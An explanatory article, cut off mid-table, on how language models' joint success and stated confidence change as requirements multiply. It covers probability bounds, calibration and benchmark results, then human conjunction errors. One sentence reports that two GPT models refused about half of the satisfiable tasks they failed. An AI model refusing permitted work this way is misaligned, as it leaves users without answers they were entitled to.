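# Does a language model's confidence fall as the requirements of a task multiply?

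## The question and the probability behind it

Most requests to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come with conditions that the answer must meet. A user can also ask the model for the probability that its answer meets them all. People who build on these systems would like to use that probability to decide which answers to accept and which to check by hand. Each further condition is one more way for the answer to fail, so the probability should usually fall as the number of conditions grows. The quick way to work out how far is to multiply together the probabilities of meeting each condition, but this is correct only if the conditions are independent, and in real tasks they may not be.

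Suppose a user asks a language model for a blog post about a trip to Japan and sets ten conditions, including that the post contain one particular word, avoid another, stay under a certain length, use bullet points, keep to lower case, have no commas and end on a given phrase. The model writes the post. The user then asks whether it meets all ten conditions, and the model puts the chance at 90%. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used requests like this in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave language models 216 writing tasks, each with anything from one to ten conditions. They used only conditions that a short program can check, and only combinations that a single text can satisfy.

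A *requirement* is one condition that an answer must meet; papers in this field also call it a "constraint" or "instruction". *Joint success* means meeting every requirement of a task at once, and *joint confidence* is the probability the model gives that it has done so, which is 90% here. Each requirement gets a score of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not, so the product of the ten scores is 1 only if the answer meets all ten. The average of these products over many answers is the rate of joint success, while the average of the individual scores is the *per-requirement success rate*. A post that misses one requirement out of ten counts as a failure on the first measure and a 90% success on the second, so the same set of answers can have a high per-requirement success rate and a low rate of joint success.

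A per-requirement rate also means little unless you know how many other requirements came with it. When Harada and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to write code with a maximum line length, its code met the limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule and 20% when there were five others.

### Multiplying, and what holds without it

For any two events A and B,

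P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Let A be the event that the post avoids the forbidden word, and B the event that it stays under the length limit. The probability of both is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The second factor is the chance of staying under the limit *among posts that avoid the word*, which may be higher or lower than the chance among posts in general. With ten requirements, the probability of meeting them all is the chance of meeting the first, times the chance of meeting the second given the first, times the chance of meeting the third given the first two, and so on to the tenth. This rule holds for any events.

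It is hard to use, though, because nobody knows the conditional probabilities. The usual shortcut is to assume that the requirements are independent, meaning that an answer's probability of meeting one doesn't depend on which of the others it meets. The probability of meeting them all is then the product of the individual probabilities, called the *product baseline* here. For ten requirements at 0.95 each, the baseline is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. At 0.90 each, it is about 0.35.

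If independence fails, the separate probabilities no longer fix joint success, but they do confine it to a range. The limits go back to George Boole in the nineteenth century. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a study of how many assigned values a small model can recall at once, apply them to exactly this kind of problem. For N requirements with probabilities p,

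max(0, sum of p − (N − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ smallest p.

The upper limit holds because an answer that meets every requirement also meets the hardest one, so complete successes cannot be more common than successes on that requirement. The lower limit comes from counting misses. If a hundred posts have ten requirements each, and each requirement has a 5% chance of being missed, the posts will contain about fifty misses in total. Every failed post has at least one miss, so at most about fifty posts can fail.

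| Requirements (N) | Lowest possible, p = 0.95 | Product, p = 0.95 | Highest possible, p = 0.95 | Lowest possible, p = 0.90 | Product, p = 0.90 | Highest possible, p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

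When misses are rare, the product of the individual probabilities is just above the lowest possible probability of meeting every requirement, and most of the possible range lies above it. By twenty requirements, the range rules out almost no values. As Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, the same average success on single items can go with very different chances of getting every item right, so a test that asks about one item at a time cannot determine that chance.

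The lower limit also shows how likely success on each requirement must be to guarantee a given chance of joint success. A 99% chance of meeting each of ten requirements guarantees at least a 90% chance of meeting them all, however the failures are related. If failures are independent, each requirement needs a 98.95% chance, which is almost the same. So unless failures cluster, a model's 90% confidence that it will meet all ten implies about a 1% chance of failing each one.

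### The opening case

Suppose the user now asks about the ten requirements one at a time, and the model gives 0.95 for each. The probability of meeting all ten must then lie between 0.50 and 0.95. The stated 0.90 is in that range, so it is consistent with the ten separate answers, even though multiplying them gives 0.60.

However, the model's figures imply an odd pattern of misses. With a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, a hundred posts would contain fifty misses on average. If ninety of the posts are perfect, the other ten must average five misses each. The writer would therefore nearly always meet every requirement but, when something went wrong, would miss half of them. If the requirements were independent, about forty posts would fail, with an average of 1.25 misses each. The product rule shows the same oddity. For the probability of meeting all ten requirements to be 0.90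 when the probability of meeting the first is 0.95, the other nine probabilities in the product must average about 0.994. Each of those is the chance of meeting one more requirement given that the post has met all the earlier ones, so the chance of a miss at each step would average about 0.6%, compared with 5% under independence.

This is something one can check, given a batch of answers and a program that marks them. In general,

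misses per failed answer = N × (1 − average p) / (1 − joint success).

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations that carry several requirements. On tasks with ten to fourteen items, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about two misses per failed answer, as calculated from its overall rates. If the blog posts failed in the same way, the fifty misses would be spread over twenty-five posts and joint success would be 0.75, well below the stated 0.90 and well above the 0.60 that comes from multiplying. The tasks are different, so 0.75 is only a rough guide, but it shows how a count of misses can narrow the wide range that the separate probabilities allow.

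### When failures share a cause

Misses can cluster even when no requirement affects another, simply because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model has a 0.99 chance of meeting each requirement on half of all tasks and a 0.81 chance on the other half, with misses independent within each task. The average chance is 0.90. If each task has ten requirements, the model meets all ten on 90% of the easy tasks (0.99 to the tenth power) and 12% of the hard ones, which is 51% of tasks overall. Raising the average of 0.90 to the tenth power would give an estimate of only 35%.

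Multiplying the average success rates always underestimates joint success when easy tasks are easy for every requirement and hard tasks are hard for every requirement. The average of the tenth powers is never less than the tenth power of the average, because the curve bends upwards and easy tasks raise the average more than hard tasks lower it. The error also grows with the number of requirements. In the same example with only two requirements, joint success is 81.8% and the product is 81.0%, a difference that most experiments would miss. With twenty requirements, joint success is 42% and the product is 12%.

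This dependence is easy to overlook because it looks weak between any two requirements. In the example, the correlation between success on one requirement and success on another is just 0.09. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured such correlations for 601 pairs of requirements, found a mean of 0.067, and described this as near-independence. That seems fair for individual pairs, but in the example a correlation of roughly that size raised joint success on ten requirements from 35% to 51%. A small average correlation between pairs therefore doesn't by itself justify multiplying ten or twelve probabilities together.

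Difficult tasks are one shared cause, and Xu and colleagues use them to explain why all fourteen models in their test did better than the product predicts. Another is a feature of the answer that several requirements depend on. The strongest correlations Vasileva found came from this second cause. If a text has the wrong number of sentences, it fails every requirement that involves counting sentences.

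Dependence can also push joint success below the product. A tight word limit and a long list of compulsory words conflict, so a text that satisfies one is more likely to miss the other. The misses are then spread over more answers, which leaves fewer answers that meet both requirements. The lower limit in the table is the extreme case, in which no answer misses more than one requirement.

Multiplication can also go wrong, regardless of dependence, if the probabilities are the wrong ones. When Harada and colleagues predicted joint success on ten requirements by multiplying success rates measured with each requirement on its own, their predictions were off by 0.34 on average. The average error was 0.02 when they used rates measured with the other nine requirements present. For the models they tested, mostly from 2024, nearly all of the first method's error arose because each requirement was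 harder to meet alongside the others, and very little came from clustering of failures.

So the product is only a baseline, and a joint confidence above it may be correct if failures cluster. The right figure also depends on how much the person or system giving it can tell about the task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 51% is right for someone who cannot tell which sort of task this is. Someone who can tell should give 90% for an easy one and 12% for a hard one. The model's 90% for the blog post might be exactly right if it could tell the task was easy, but then it should have given 0.99 for each requirement instead of 0.95.

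### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain these figures from models mainly in two ways. *Verbal confidence* is a probability that the model states in words or figures in reply to a question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, for instance, let the model answer, then asked it for the probability that its guess was correct, with no other words, and read the number off the reply. *Sampling-based confidence* involves no such question. The researcher puts the same problem to the model several times and takes the share of answers that agree, so that twelve matching answers out of sixteen count as a confidence of 0.75. The assumption, which may be false, is that a model varies its answers to the extent that it is unsure of them. (A less common method asks the model whether an answer is true or false and reads off the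 probability it assigns to the word "True".)

Verbal confidence stated before a model answers can reflect the number and difficulty of the requirements, but only confidence stated afterward can also reflect mistakes in the answer. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models working at a computer's command line, measures confidence beforehand. The model sees only the task instruction and estimates its chance of success before it starts. The researchers average five such estimates and compare the result with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts.

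The evidence is mixed on whether sampling-based or verbal confidence is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues, using sixteen samples, found sampling-based confidence far better on 1,500 short factual questions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) used mostly multiple-choice and mathematical questions and found verbal confidence slightly better on average when both methods had the same number of samples, up to eight. Averaging the two worked better than either alone. The studies may disagree because of differences in the questions, the wording of the prompt or the number of samples. Verbal confidence is the natural measure for a blog post with ten requirements. Two posts will never agree word for word, and completely different posts can both meet all ten requirements, so agreement between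 samples doesn't directly measure joint success.

### Coherence, calibration and discrimination

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Testing for coherence doesn't require knowing whether the post met any of the requirements. The traditional argument for caring about coherence, which Matta and colleagues take from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, treats each stated probability as a price at which the speaker will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

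Suppose the model gives 0.95 for the third requirement and 0.97 for all ten, and trades tickets that pay $1 at those probabilities. A trader can buy the ticket on the third requirement for 95 cents and sell the ticket on all ten for 97. The trader keeps at least the 2-cent difference, because the first ticket pays whenever the second does. Joint confidence can also be too low. If the model gives 0.95 for each of the ten requirements and 0.40 for all ten together, the trader can sell it the ten single tickets for $9.50 and buy the joint ticket for 40 cents, which leaves $9.10. If the post misses at least one requirement, the trader pays out at most $9. If it meets all ten, the trader pays out $10 and collects $1. The model loses at least 10 cents in both cases, because 0.40 is below the lower limit of 0.50.

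It makes no difference if the questions come in separate conversations, since they still concern the same post. The 0.97 is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Five recent models committed it on between none and a tenth of the English items in *OptimismBench* (2026). The 0.90 in the opening case breaks no rule. A sharper test also requires conditional probabilities, because the product rule then gives one exact figure for the whole instead of a range. Matta and colleagues run such a test with two-step questions. They compare confidence in the full answer with the product of confidence in the first step and confidence in the second step given a correct first step.

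*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives answers a confidence of 0.60, 60% of them succeed. Measuring calibration requires many answers. Researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and success rate across the bins. A well-known weakness is that a model can have zero calibration error by giving its overall success rate as its confidence for every answer.

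This weakness is central when requirements multiply. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks with one, five, ten and twenty requirements, and a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently. Averaged over the test, joint success is 67%. A model that answers "67%" to everything is perfectly calibrated on this test, although the figure is 28 points too low for a single requirement and 31 points too high for twenty. Its confidence does not fall as requirements are added, but the overall calibration score does not show this. Detecting it requires measuring calibration separately for each number of requirements.

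*Discrimination* means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn success has higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Ties matter here because stated confidence often bunches at one or two values. The model that always gives 67% produces only ties and scores exactly 0.5.

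Real measurements also show that confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in discrimination. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), verbal and sampling-based confidence had statistically indistinguishable calibration errors of 0.036 and 0.043, but sampling-based confidence scored more than twice as high on a measure of how much success rates differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

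AUROC can also mislead when tasks differ in length. Suppose a model never looks at its answers and only counts the requirements, multiplying by 0.95 for each one. Its stated confidence is 0.95 for one requirement, 0.77 for five, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. On the same test its AUROC is 0.78, which could be mistaken for good self-knowledge. On the ten-requirement tasks alone it is 0.5, because every answer gets the same confidence. Counting requirements correctly is useful, and it is the ability the opening question is about, but it is different from noticing that a particular post contains a comma.

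### Three comparisons

For any task with several requirements there are stated probabilities, for the whole and for each part, and there are actual success rates for the whole and for each part. Three comparisons among these figures do most of the work:

1. Stated joint confidence against the stated confidence in the parts. This tests coherence.
2. Stated joint confidence against actual joint success. This tests calibration.
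3. Actual joint success against actual success on the parts, measured with all the requirements present. This shows *dependence*, the tendency of failures to occur together, which makes joint success differ from the product baseline.

The third doesn't involve confidence, but it is needed to tell whether a joint confidence above the product is a fault. The first two are both needed because different faults can make a joint confidence far too high. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 for meeting all ten requirements of a task. It may have correctly given 0.95 for each part but combined the parts badly, when actual joint success is 0.60. Or it may have given 0.99 for each part and multiplied correctly to get 0.90, when the true rate per part is 0.90 and joint success is 0.35. A model with this second fault passes every test of coherence, and teaching it to multiply would not help because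 it already multiplies correctly.

The model may also not combine probabilities at all, and give a figure like 0.90 or 0.95 whether the task has one requirement, ten or twenty. This is *saturation*, in which stated confidence stays near 100% whatever the task. Saturation can look like coherence: Matta and colleagues found that verbal confidence came close to satisfying the product rule in their two-step questions, and attributed this to saturation, since multiplying two values near 1.0 gives another value near 1.0. Varying the number of requirements while keeping the rest of the task the same would reveal saturation, because the stated confidence would barely change.

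## How often models meet every requirement at once

A model's confidence that it will meet every requirement should fall about as fast as its rate of doing so. Three sets of measurements show that this rate falls steeply as requirements are added, even for models that seldom miss any one requirement. The researchers explain the fall differently, disagreeing on whether a requirement gets harder when others accompany it and on whether misses are independent. An estimate of how often a model will meet every requirement, including the model's own estimate, can be wrong if it overlooks either effect.

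### Up to ten requirements, on older models

The earliest of the three, by Harada and colleagues, appeared in September 2025 and mostly covers models from 2024. Its writing test, ManyIFEval, is the one with the blog post about Japan. It uses 15 of the 25 requirement types in IFEval, an older collection whose requirements a program can check. The researchers dropped types that were hard to combine with others or that models nearly always failed. A second test, StyleMBPP, has 500 short Python problems with one to six style rules, such as including a licence notice in the file, describing every function and keeping lines to 79 characters or fewer. In both tests, the task stays the same while the number of requirements changes, so harder tasks cannot explain a lower score. Programs mark the answers because GPT-4o passed far too many when the researchers tried it as a judge.

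Joint success on ManyIFEval fell like this:

| Model | 1 requirement | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Per-requirement rate with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
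| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

These models perform almost equally well with one requirement, but with ten, the share of responses that meet them all ranges from 2% to 78%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both score 95% with one requirement, so you couldn't predict from that score which of them would nearly always fail the longer tasks.

The last column explains most of the spread. Claude's per-requirement rate hardly changed as requirements were added, while Qwen's fell from 0.95 to 0.75. Such declines are why rates measured one requirement at a time predicted joint success so poorly. At five requirements, those predictions were already off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.04 for predictions from rates measured with all five present. The researchers multiplied the rates of the specific requirements in each task, so a change in the mix of requirements can't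 explain the difference. On this test, failures were close to independent, and the poor predictions came from using success rates measured in an easier situation.

StyleMBPP shows a different mistake, which is to estimate joint success from the average success rate per rule. With all six style rules in force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of them on average. Raising 0.80 to the sixth power predicts that 26% of its programs would meet all six, but only 1% did. The cause is the limit on line length, which Claude kept to 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Multiplying the six separate rates predicts the low joint success with an average error of 0.01.

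It is also doubtful that the number of rules itself made the line limit hard. Suppose a model always failed tasks that included one particular pair of the six rules and passed all the others. If tasks drew their rules evenly, the model would pass 93% of tasks with two rules, 80% with three, 60% with four, 33% with five and none with six. Claude met every rule in 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1% of those tasks, which follows that pattern closely. The rule that conflicts with the line limit may be the licence notice, a long block of text that a model could easily write without line breaks. So when a model meets a requirement less often as others are added, the cause may be a general load on the model, or it may be that longer lists are more likely to contain two requirements that interfere with each other, even though an answer can satisfy both.

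Harada and colleagues also predicted joint success from the number of requirements alone, using a logistic regression for each model in which each added requirement changes the log-odds of joint success by a fixed amount. On new tasks with unfamiliar combinations of requirements, the average error was 0.04 at five requirements and 0.02 at ten, and including which requirements the task contained barely reduced it. About 500 marked answers were enough to fit the regression. Joint confidence based only on a model's past results and the number of requirements would therefore have been roughly right on average. Extrapolation was less reliable. A regression fitted on tasks with up to nine requirements was off by 0.03 at ten, but one fitted on tasks with up to five was off by 0.15.

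### Up to twelve requirements, on newer models

Vasileva tested fifteen newer models in August 2026 with Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which combines between one and twelve requirements from a pool of 36 types. In a typical task, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and three compulsory words. Many of the other types, such as an exact character count or a sentence that correctly states the text's total word count, are harder than anything in ManyIFEval. Programs again do all the marking, and Vasileva's software rejects contradictory combinations of requirements before they are used.

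With one requirement the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, joint success was 5.7%, and with twelve it was 1.4%. The per-requirement success rate fell much more gently. With k requirements in the task it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

so each added requirement left 92.2% of the previous rate. Vasileva fitted this curve on tasks with up to eight requirements, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

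The best model, GPT-5.5, met a single requirement 98.4% of the time. Its rate of meeting every requirement at once first dropped below 50% at seven requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped below 50% at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four and the other twelve models at three or fewer. Newer versions did better within each family. For example, GPT-5.2 dropped below 50% at two requirements, GPT-5.4 Pro at three and GPT-5.5 at seven. The scores also depend partly on whether a model produces a complete answer in the required form. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens (word-pieces), and second when Vasileva raised the limit to 16,384. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable tasks that they failed.

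Marking by program can wrongly fail or pass an answer. On one ordering puzzle, the program had wrongly failed about 27% of a sample of failed answers because it could not read lists in unexpected formats. On a requirement to include code blocks, 82% of the answers that passed contained empty ones. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall shape of the curve, but the exact levels are somewhat uncertain.

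### Whether failures are independent

On tasks with eight requirements, models met all eight about seventy times as often as they would have if failures were independent. The average success rate per requirement was 40.7%, and 0.407 to the eighth power is 0.08%. This does not fit Vasileva's conclusion that failures are nearly independent and that the rate of meeting every requirement is therefore approximately the product of the separate rates.

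Some of that gap comes from averaging strong and weak models, which has the same effect as averaging easy and hard tasks. With eight requirements, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them, which gives a product of 17%. For most of the other models, the product is well under 1%. The fifteen models' products average 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that. The 1.5% figure is a fairer baseline than 0.08%, but still about a quarter of the 5.7% that Vasileva observed.

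Vasileva reports that joint success exceeds the independence prediction, and calls the surplus an artefact of base rates. The calculation of that surplus is flawed. It gives 26.4 points for tasks with one requirement, where the surplus should be zero because joint success and the per-requirement rate are the same thing. Observed success on those tasks is 70.7%, so the prediction was about 44%, close to the average success rate of 42.8% over tasks of every length. The baseline therefore seems to use rates pooled over all lengths, which are much too low for short tasks and too high for the longest ones.

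At eight requirements this matters little, because the pooled rate and the rate for that length are nearly equal. Joint success there was about 4 points above the rate expected under independence, which was therefore roughly 1.7%, so the models did more than three times as well as expected. At twelve requirements, joint success was only 1.4% and the surplus was 1.0 point. The expected rate must have been about 0.4%, and the models again did more than three times as well. Vasileva reads the smaller surplus as a return to independence, but it shrank because both rates are approaching zero.

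The accuracy of the fitted curve also doesn't support the idea that models miss each requirement independently. The curve describes how often models meet single requirements, so it would fit equally well whether the misses were scattered or bunched together.

Looking at each model separately gives a cleaner test because it avoids pooling strong and weak models. Vasileva reports the number of requirements at which each model's joint success rate first fell below 50%, so the rate just before that point was at least 50%. The table compares this with the model's per-requirement rate raised to the power of the number of requirements, and does the same for the other two studies.

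| Source and model | Requirements | Per-requirement rate | Product | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva, GPT-5.5 | 6 | 86% | 40% | at least 50% |
| Vasileva, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 80% | 33% | at least 50% |
| Vasileva, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 72% | 37% | at least 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 14 models | 2 | 40% | 17% | 20.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 14 models | 3 | 38% | 6% | 12.5% |
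| Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o | 10 | 85% | 20% | 21% |

Differences in difficulty between types of requirement are not enough to explain the surplus in Vasileva's data. Random selection gives some tasks mostly easy requirements and others mostly hard ones, which raises average joint success. It also mixes easy and hard requirements within each task, which lowers the average, and the two effects cancel exactly when the draws are independent. The draws were not quite independent, because the software rejected 61% of combinations at six requirements and 82% at eight, so some of the surplus may come from which combinations it accepted.

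More of it probably comes from failures that affect a whole answer. A refusal fails nearly every requirement at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the requested tags in only 47% of responses. In the rest, the program graded everything the model had written, including its reasoning, and many requirements failed together. When the answer was inside the tags, it tended to meet every requirement. These failures should be the easiest for a model to report, since there is little doubt about whether it refused.

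Vasileva's main evidence that requirements fail independently is that failures on pairs of requirements were only weakly correlated, with just over half of the pairs within 0.05 of zero. But if tasks vary smoothly in difficulty and every pair has the mean correlation of 0.067, GPT-5.5 would be expected to meet all six requirements about 46% of the time, compared with 40% under independence. The published correlations are also medians across models, so they hide any model whose failures cluster strongly.

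ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the opposite verdict. Its format tasks are conversations of four to ten user turns in which the user states one, two or three requirements at different points, and a program checks whether the final reply meets all of them. Average joint success over fourteen models was 33.4% with one requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Every model did better than independence predicts, by 3.0 points on average with two requirements and 6.0 points with three. (The published rates give almost the same surpluses, 3.4 and 6.3 points, if the prediction uses success rates from tasks of the same length. Using rates from single-requirement tasks would give 8.2 and 7.5.)

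Xu and colleagues point to the difficulty of the tasks as the cause, and it certainly varied. Of the tasks they analysed, 36% were solved by no model and only 4% by every model. Uneven difficulty alone doesn't prove that failures cluster, and the surplus in joint success is better evidence, because some tasks simply contain a very hard requirement. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order, and twelve of the fourteen models never managed it.

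The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. A surplus of 3.4 points with two requirements implies a correlation of about 0.15 between success on one and success on the other, which is roughly twice Vasileva's figure but still weak. Even so, with only three requirements, the models in ComplexIF succeeded twice as often as the product of the separate success rates predicts.

The same pattern holds for longer lists of requirements. ComplexIF has a second set of tasks with looser requirements, such as keeping to a persona or a tone, which language models mostly judge. In tasks with ten to fourteen of these requirements, models met 89% of the items and completed 42% of the tasks. If each model had met items independently at its own rate, the average completion rate would have been about 26%. One judge marks all of a task's items together, and its overall impression of the reply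 could affect all the marks, so the judge may cause some of this clustering of passes and failures.

Only ManyIFEval comes close to independence at every length, possibly because of its design. Each of its longest tasks uses ten of the same fifteen fairly simple requirements, so no task is likely to be much harder than another. The product baseline seems to work best when tasks are this uniform, which is rare in ordinary use.

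### Whether each requirement gets harder in company

The studies conflict more directly on how often models meet each individual requirement. Harada and colleagues and Vasileva both found that this rate fell as lists grew, but Xu and colleagues conclude that adding requirements does not make each one harder. In their format tasks, models met each requirement on average 33% of the time with one requirement, 40% with two and 38% with three.

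The way Xu and colleagues chose their tasks probably explains the rise from 33% to 40%, which would be strange if only the number of requirements had changed. They let a strong model answer each task up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one answer met every requirement. A task with one very hard requirement was kept if the model met it once in eight attempts, while a task with three was kept only if the model met all three in the same attempt. The filter was therefore more likely to exclude hard requirements from tasks with more requirements, which would hide any tendency for requirements to become harder to meet when combined.

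Three requirements may also be too few to show the effect. In Vasileva's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 met a requirement 80% of the time when it was the only one and 77% of the time when there were three. The rate then fell more steeply, to 50% at eight and 24% at twelve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 64% to 63% between one and three. Changes this small could easily go unnoticed in ComplexIF, where Opus went from 41% to 42% and Sonnet from 35% to 38%.

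Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder to reconcile, because it fell from 91% with one requirement to 72% with three in Vasileva's tests but held steady at about 60% in ComplexIF. The trouble with answer tags may explain some of that drop.

Compliance also depends on the kind of requirement. In Vasileva's data, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only requirement and 87% of the time in tasks with eight or more. As requirements multiplied, compliance fell twice as fast for those on the structure of a text, such as the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, as for those on particular words and letters. It fell most for requirements that models came close to meeting but missed. When asked never to repeat a word, models scored 79% on a measure that gives partial credit but complied fully only 28% of the time. A requirement that the writer must keep track of until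 the last sentence has more chances to fail than one that takes a single decision, and other requirements seem to add to those chances.

This fits the results for the looser requirements in ComplexIF. Models met 84% to 93% of those requirements at every task length, and the lowest figure comes from only 24 tasks. Keeping to a persona is probably more like avoiding a word than counting sentences.

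Some requirements interfere with each other. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to twenty practical rules for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, and found that some pairs of rules helped each other while others clashed. Vasileva found a correlation below −0.05 in only one of 601 pairs, but the software had already removed combinations that no text could satisfy.

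Added requirements can also make a model worse at the task itself. Mittal (2026) reports in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* that formatting rules cut one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93% to 27%. But in StyleMBPP, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed roughly stable as style rules accumulated. When correctness is one of the user's requirements, the probability of meeting it may therefore depend on the other requirements.

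In ComplexIF, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference between four and ten user turns. Models met requirements from the first message about as often as those from the latest one. Joint success fell because several requirements were in force together, and apparently not because models forgot the early ones.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways of raising joint success, each on three models. Telling the model to plan before writing had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5 dropped below 50% one requirement earlier when it planned. In comparison runs with a larger output allowance but no planning instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 50% threshold rose from three requirements to five. Planning may therefore have seemed useful elsewhere partly because it comes with more room to write.

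Asking each model to check and revise its own answer raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's threshold moved from seven requirements to eight. DeepSeek met individual requirements least often of the three, so it had the most misses to repair.

The third method was to generate five answers and count the task as done if any of them met every requirement. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of tasks at the first attempt. If each new attempt had an independent 30% chance, 83% of tasks would succeed within five attempts (1 − 0.7^5), a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of that. The five answers to a task were nearly always different, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too.

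The same tasks keep failing, which is perhaps the study's most useful result for joint confidence. Two tasks of equal length can therefore have very different chances of success, and a model that could tell them apart would predict success better than the regression on the number of requirements. The result also means that another attempt after a failure is less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

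Reasoning before answering helps more than a planning instruction. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5 27B, its rate of meeting every requirement on the format tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and its replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Harada and colleagues found that o3-mini met all ten requirements 53% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. How confident a model should be of meeting every requirement therefore depends on how much it has reasoned, and a figure measured at one setting can be badly wrong at another.

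Mittal found that stating formatting rules more prominently and repeating them at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many settings, but compliance with all the rules at once still fell sharply as their number grew.

### Later models and longer lists

Models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have come out since these tests, so the number of requirements at which joint success drops below 50% has probably risen again. Two runs of a keyword test give some idea of the pace. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked twenty models to write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords. With all 500, the best model reached 68% accuracy, so its average report missed about 160 keywords, and its joint success rate must have been close to zero. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*,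 a post by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a rerun of the test on newer models less than a year later and puts the improvement at about tenfold.

Keywords are a relatively easy requirement, however. In Vasileva's tests, models included every compulsory word 98% of the time when that was the only requirement, and 80% of the time across tasks of all lengths. A model that can work hundreds of keywords into a report may still fail a much shorter list of requirements if one of them is an exact word count. Even if models missed far fewer requirements, their rate of meeting all of them would still fall, but on longer lists. If a model met each requirement 99.9% of the time and its misses were independent, it would complete 99% of tasks with ten requirements and 61% of tasks with 500.

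## How people judge the chance that everything goes right

People estimate the chance that everything goes right whenever they judge whether a plan will work, and psychologists have studied how well they do it since the 1950s. Their experiments show two errors, which later writers often treat as one. The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone. *Conjunctive overestimation* is judging "A and B" more probable than it is. People can make the second error without the first, for example by giving each of ten requirements a probability of 0.95 and all ten together 0.80, when the probability of meeting all ten is 0.60.

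### The Linda problem

The best-known evidence for the fallacy comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yet 89% of the undergraduates ranked it as more probable, as did 85% of the doctoral students, who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

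In a between-subject version, some undergraduates saw a list with only the combined statement and others saw one with only its two parts. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is most probable. No individual broke a rule, since nobody judged both. Tversky and Kahneman were surprised that the averages were the same when people saw both statements in one list and could have noticed the problem.

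They then made the relation between the two statements harder to miss:

| Task | Participants | Share favouring the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | Undergraduates | 85% |
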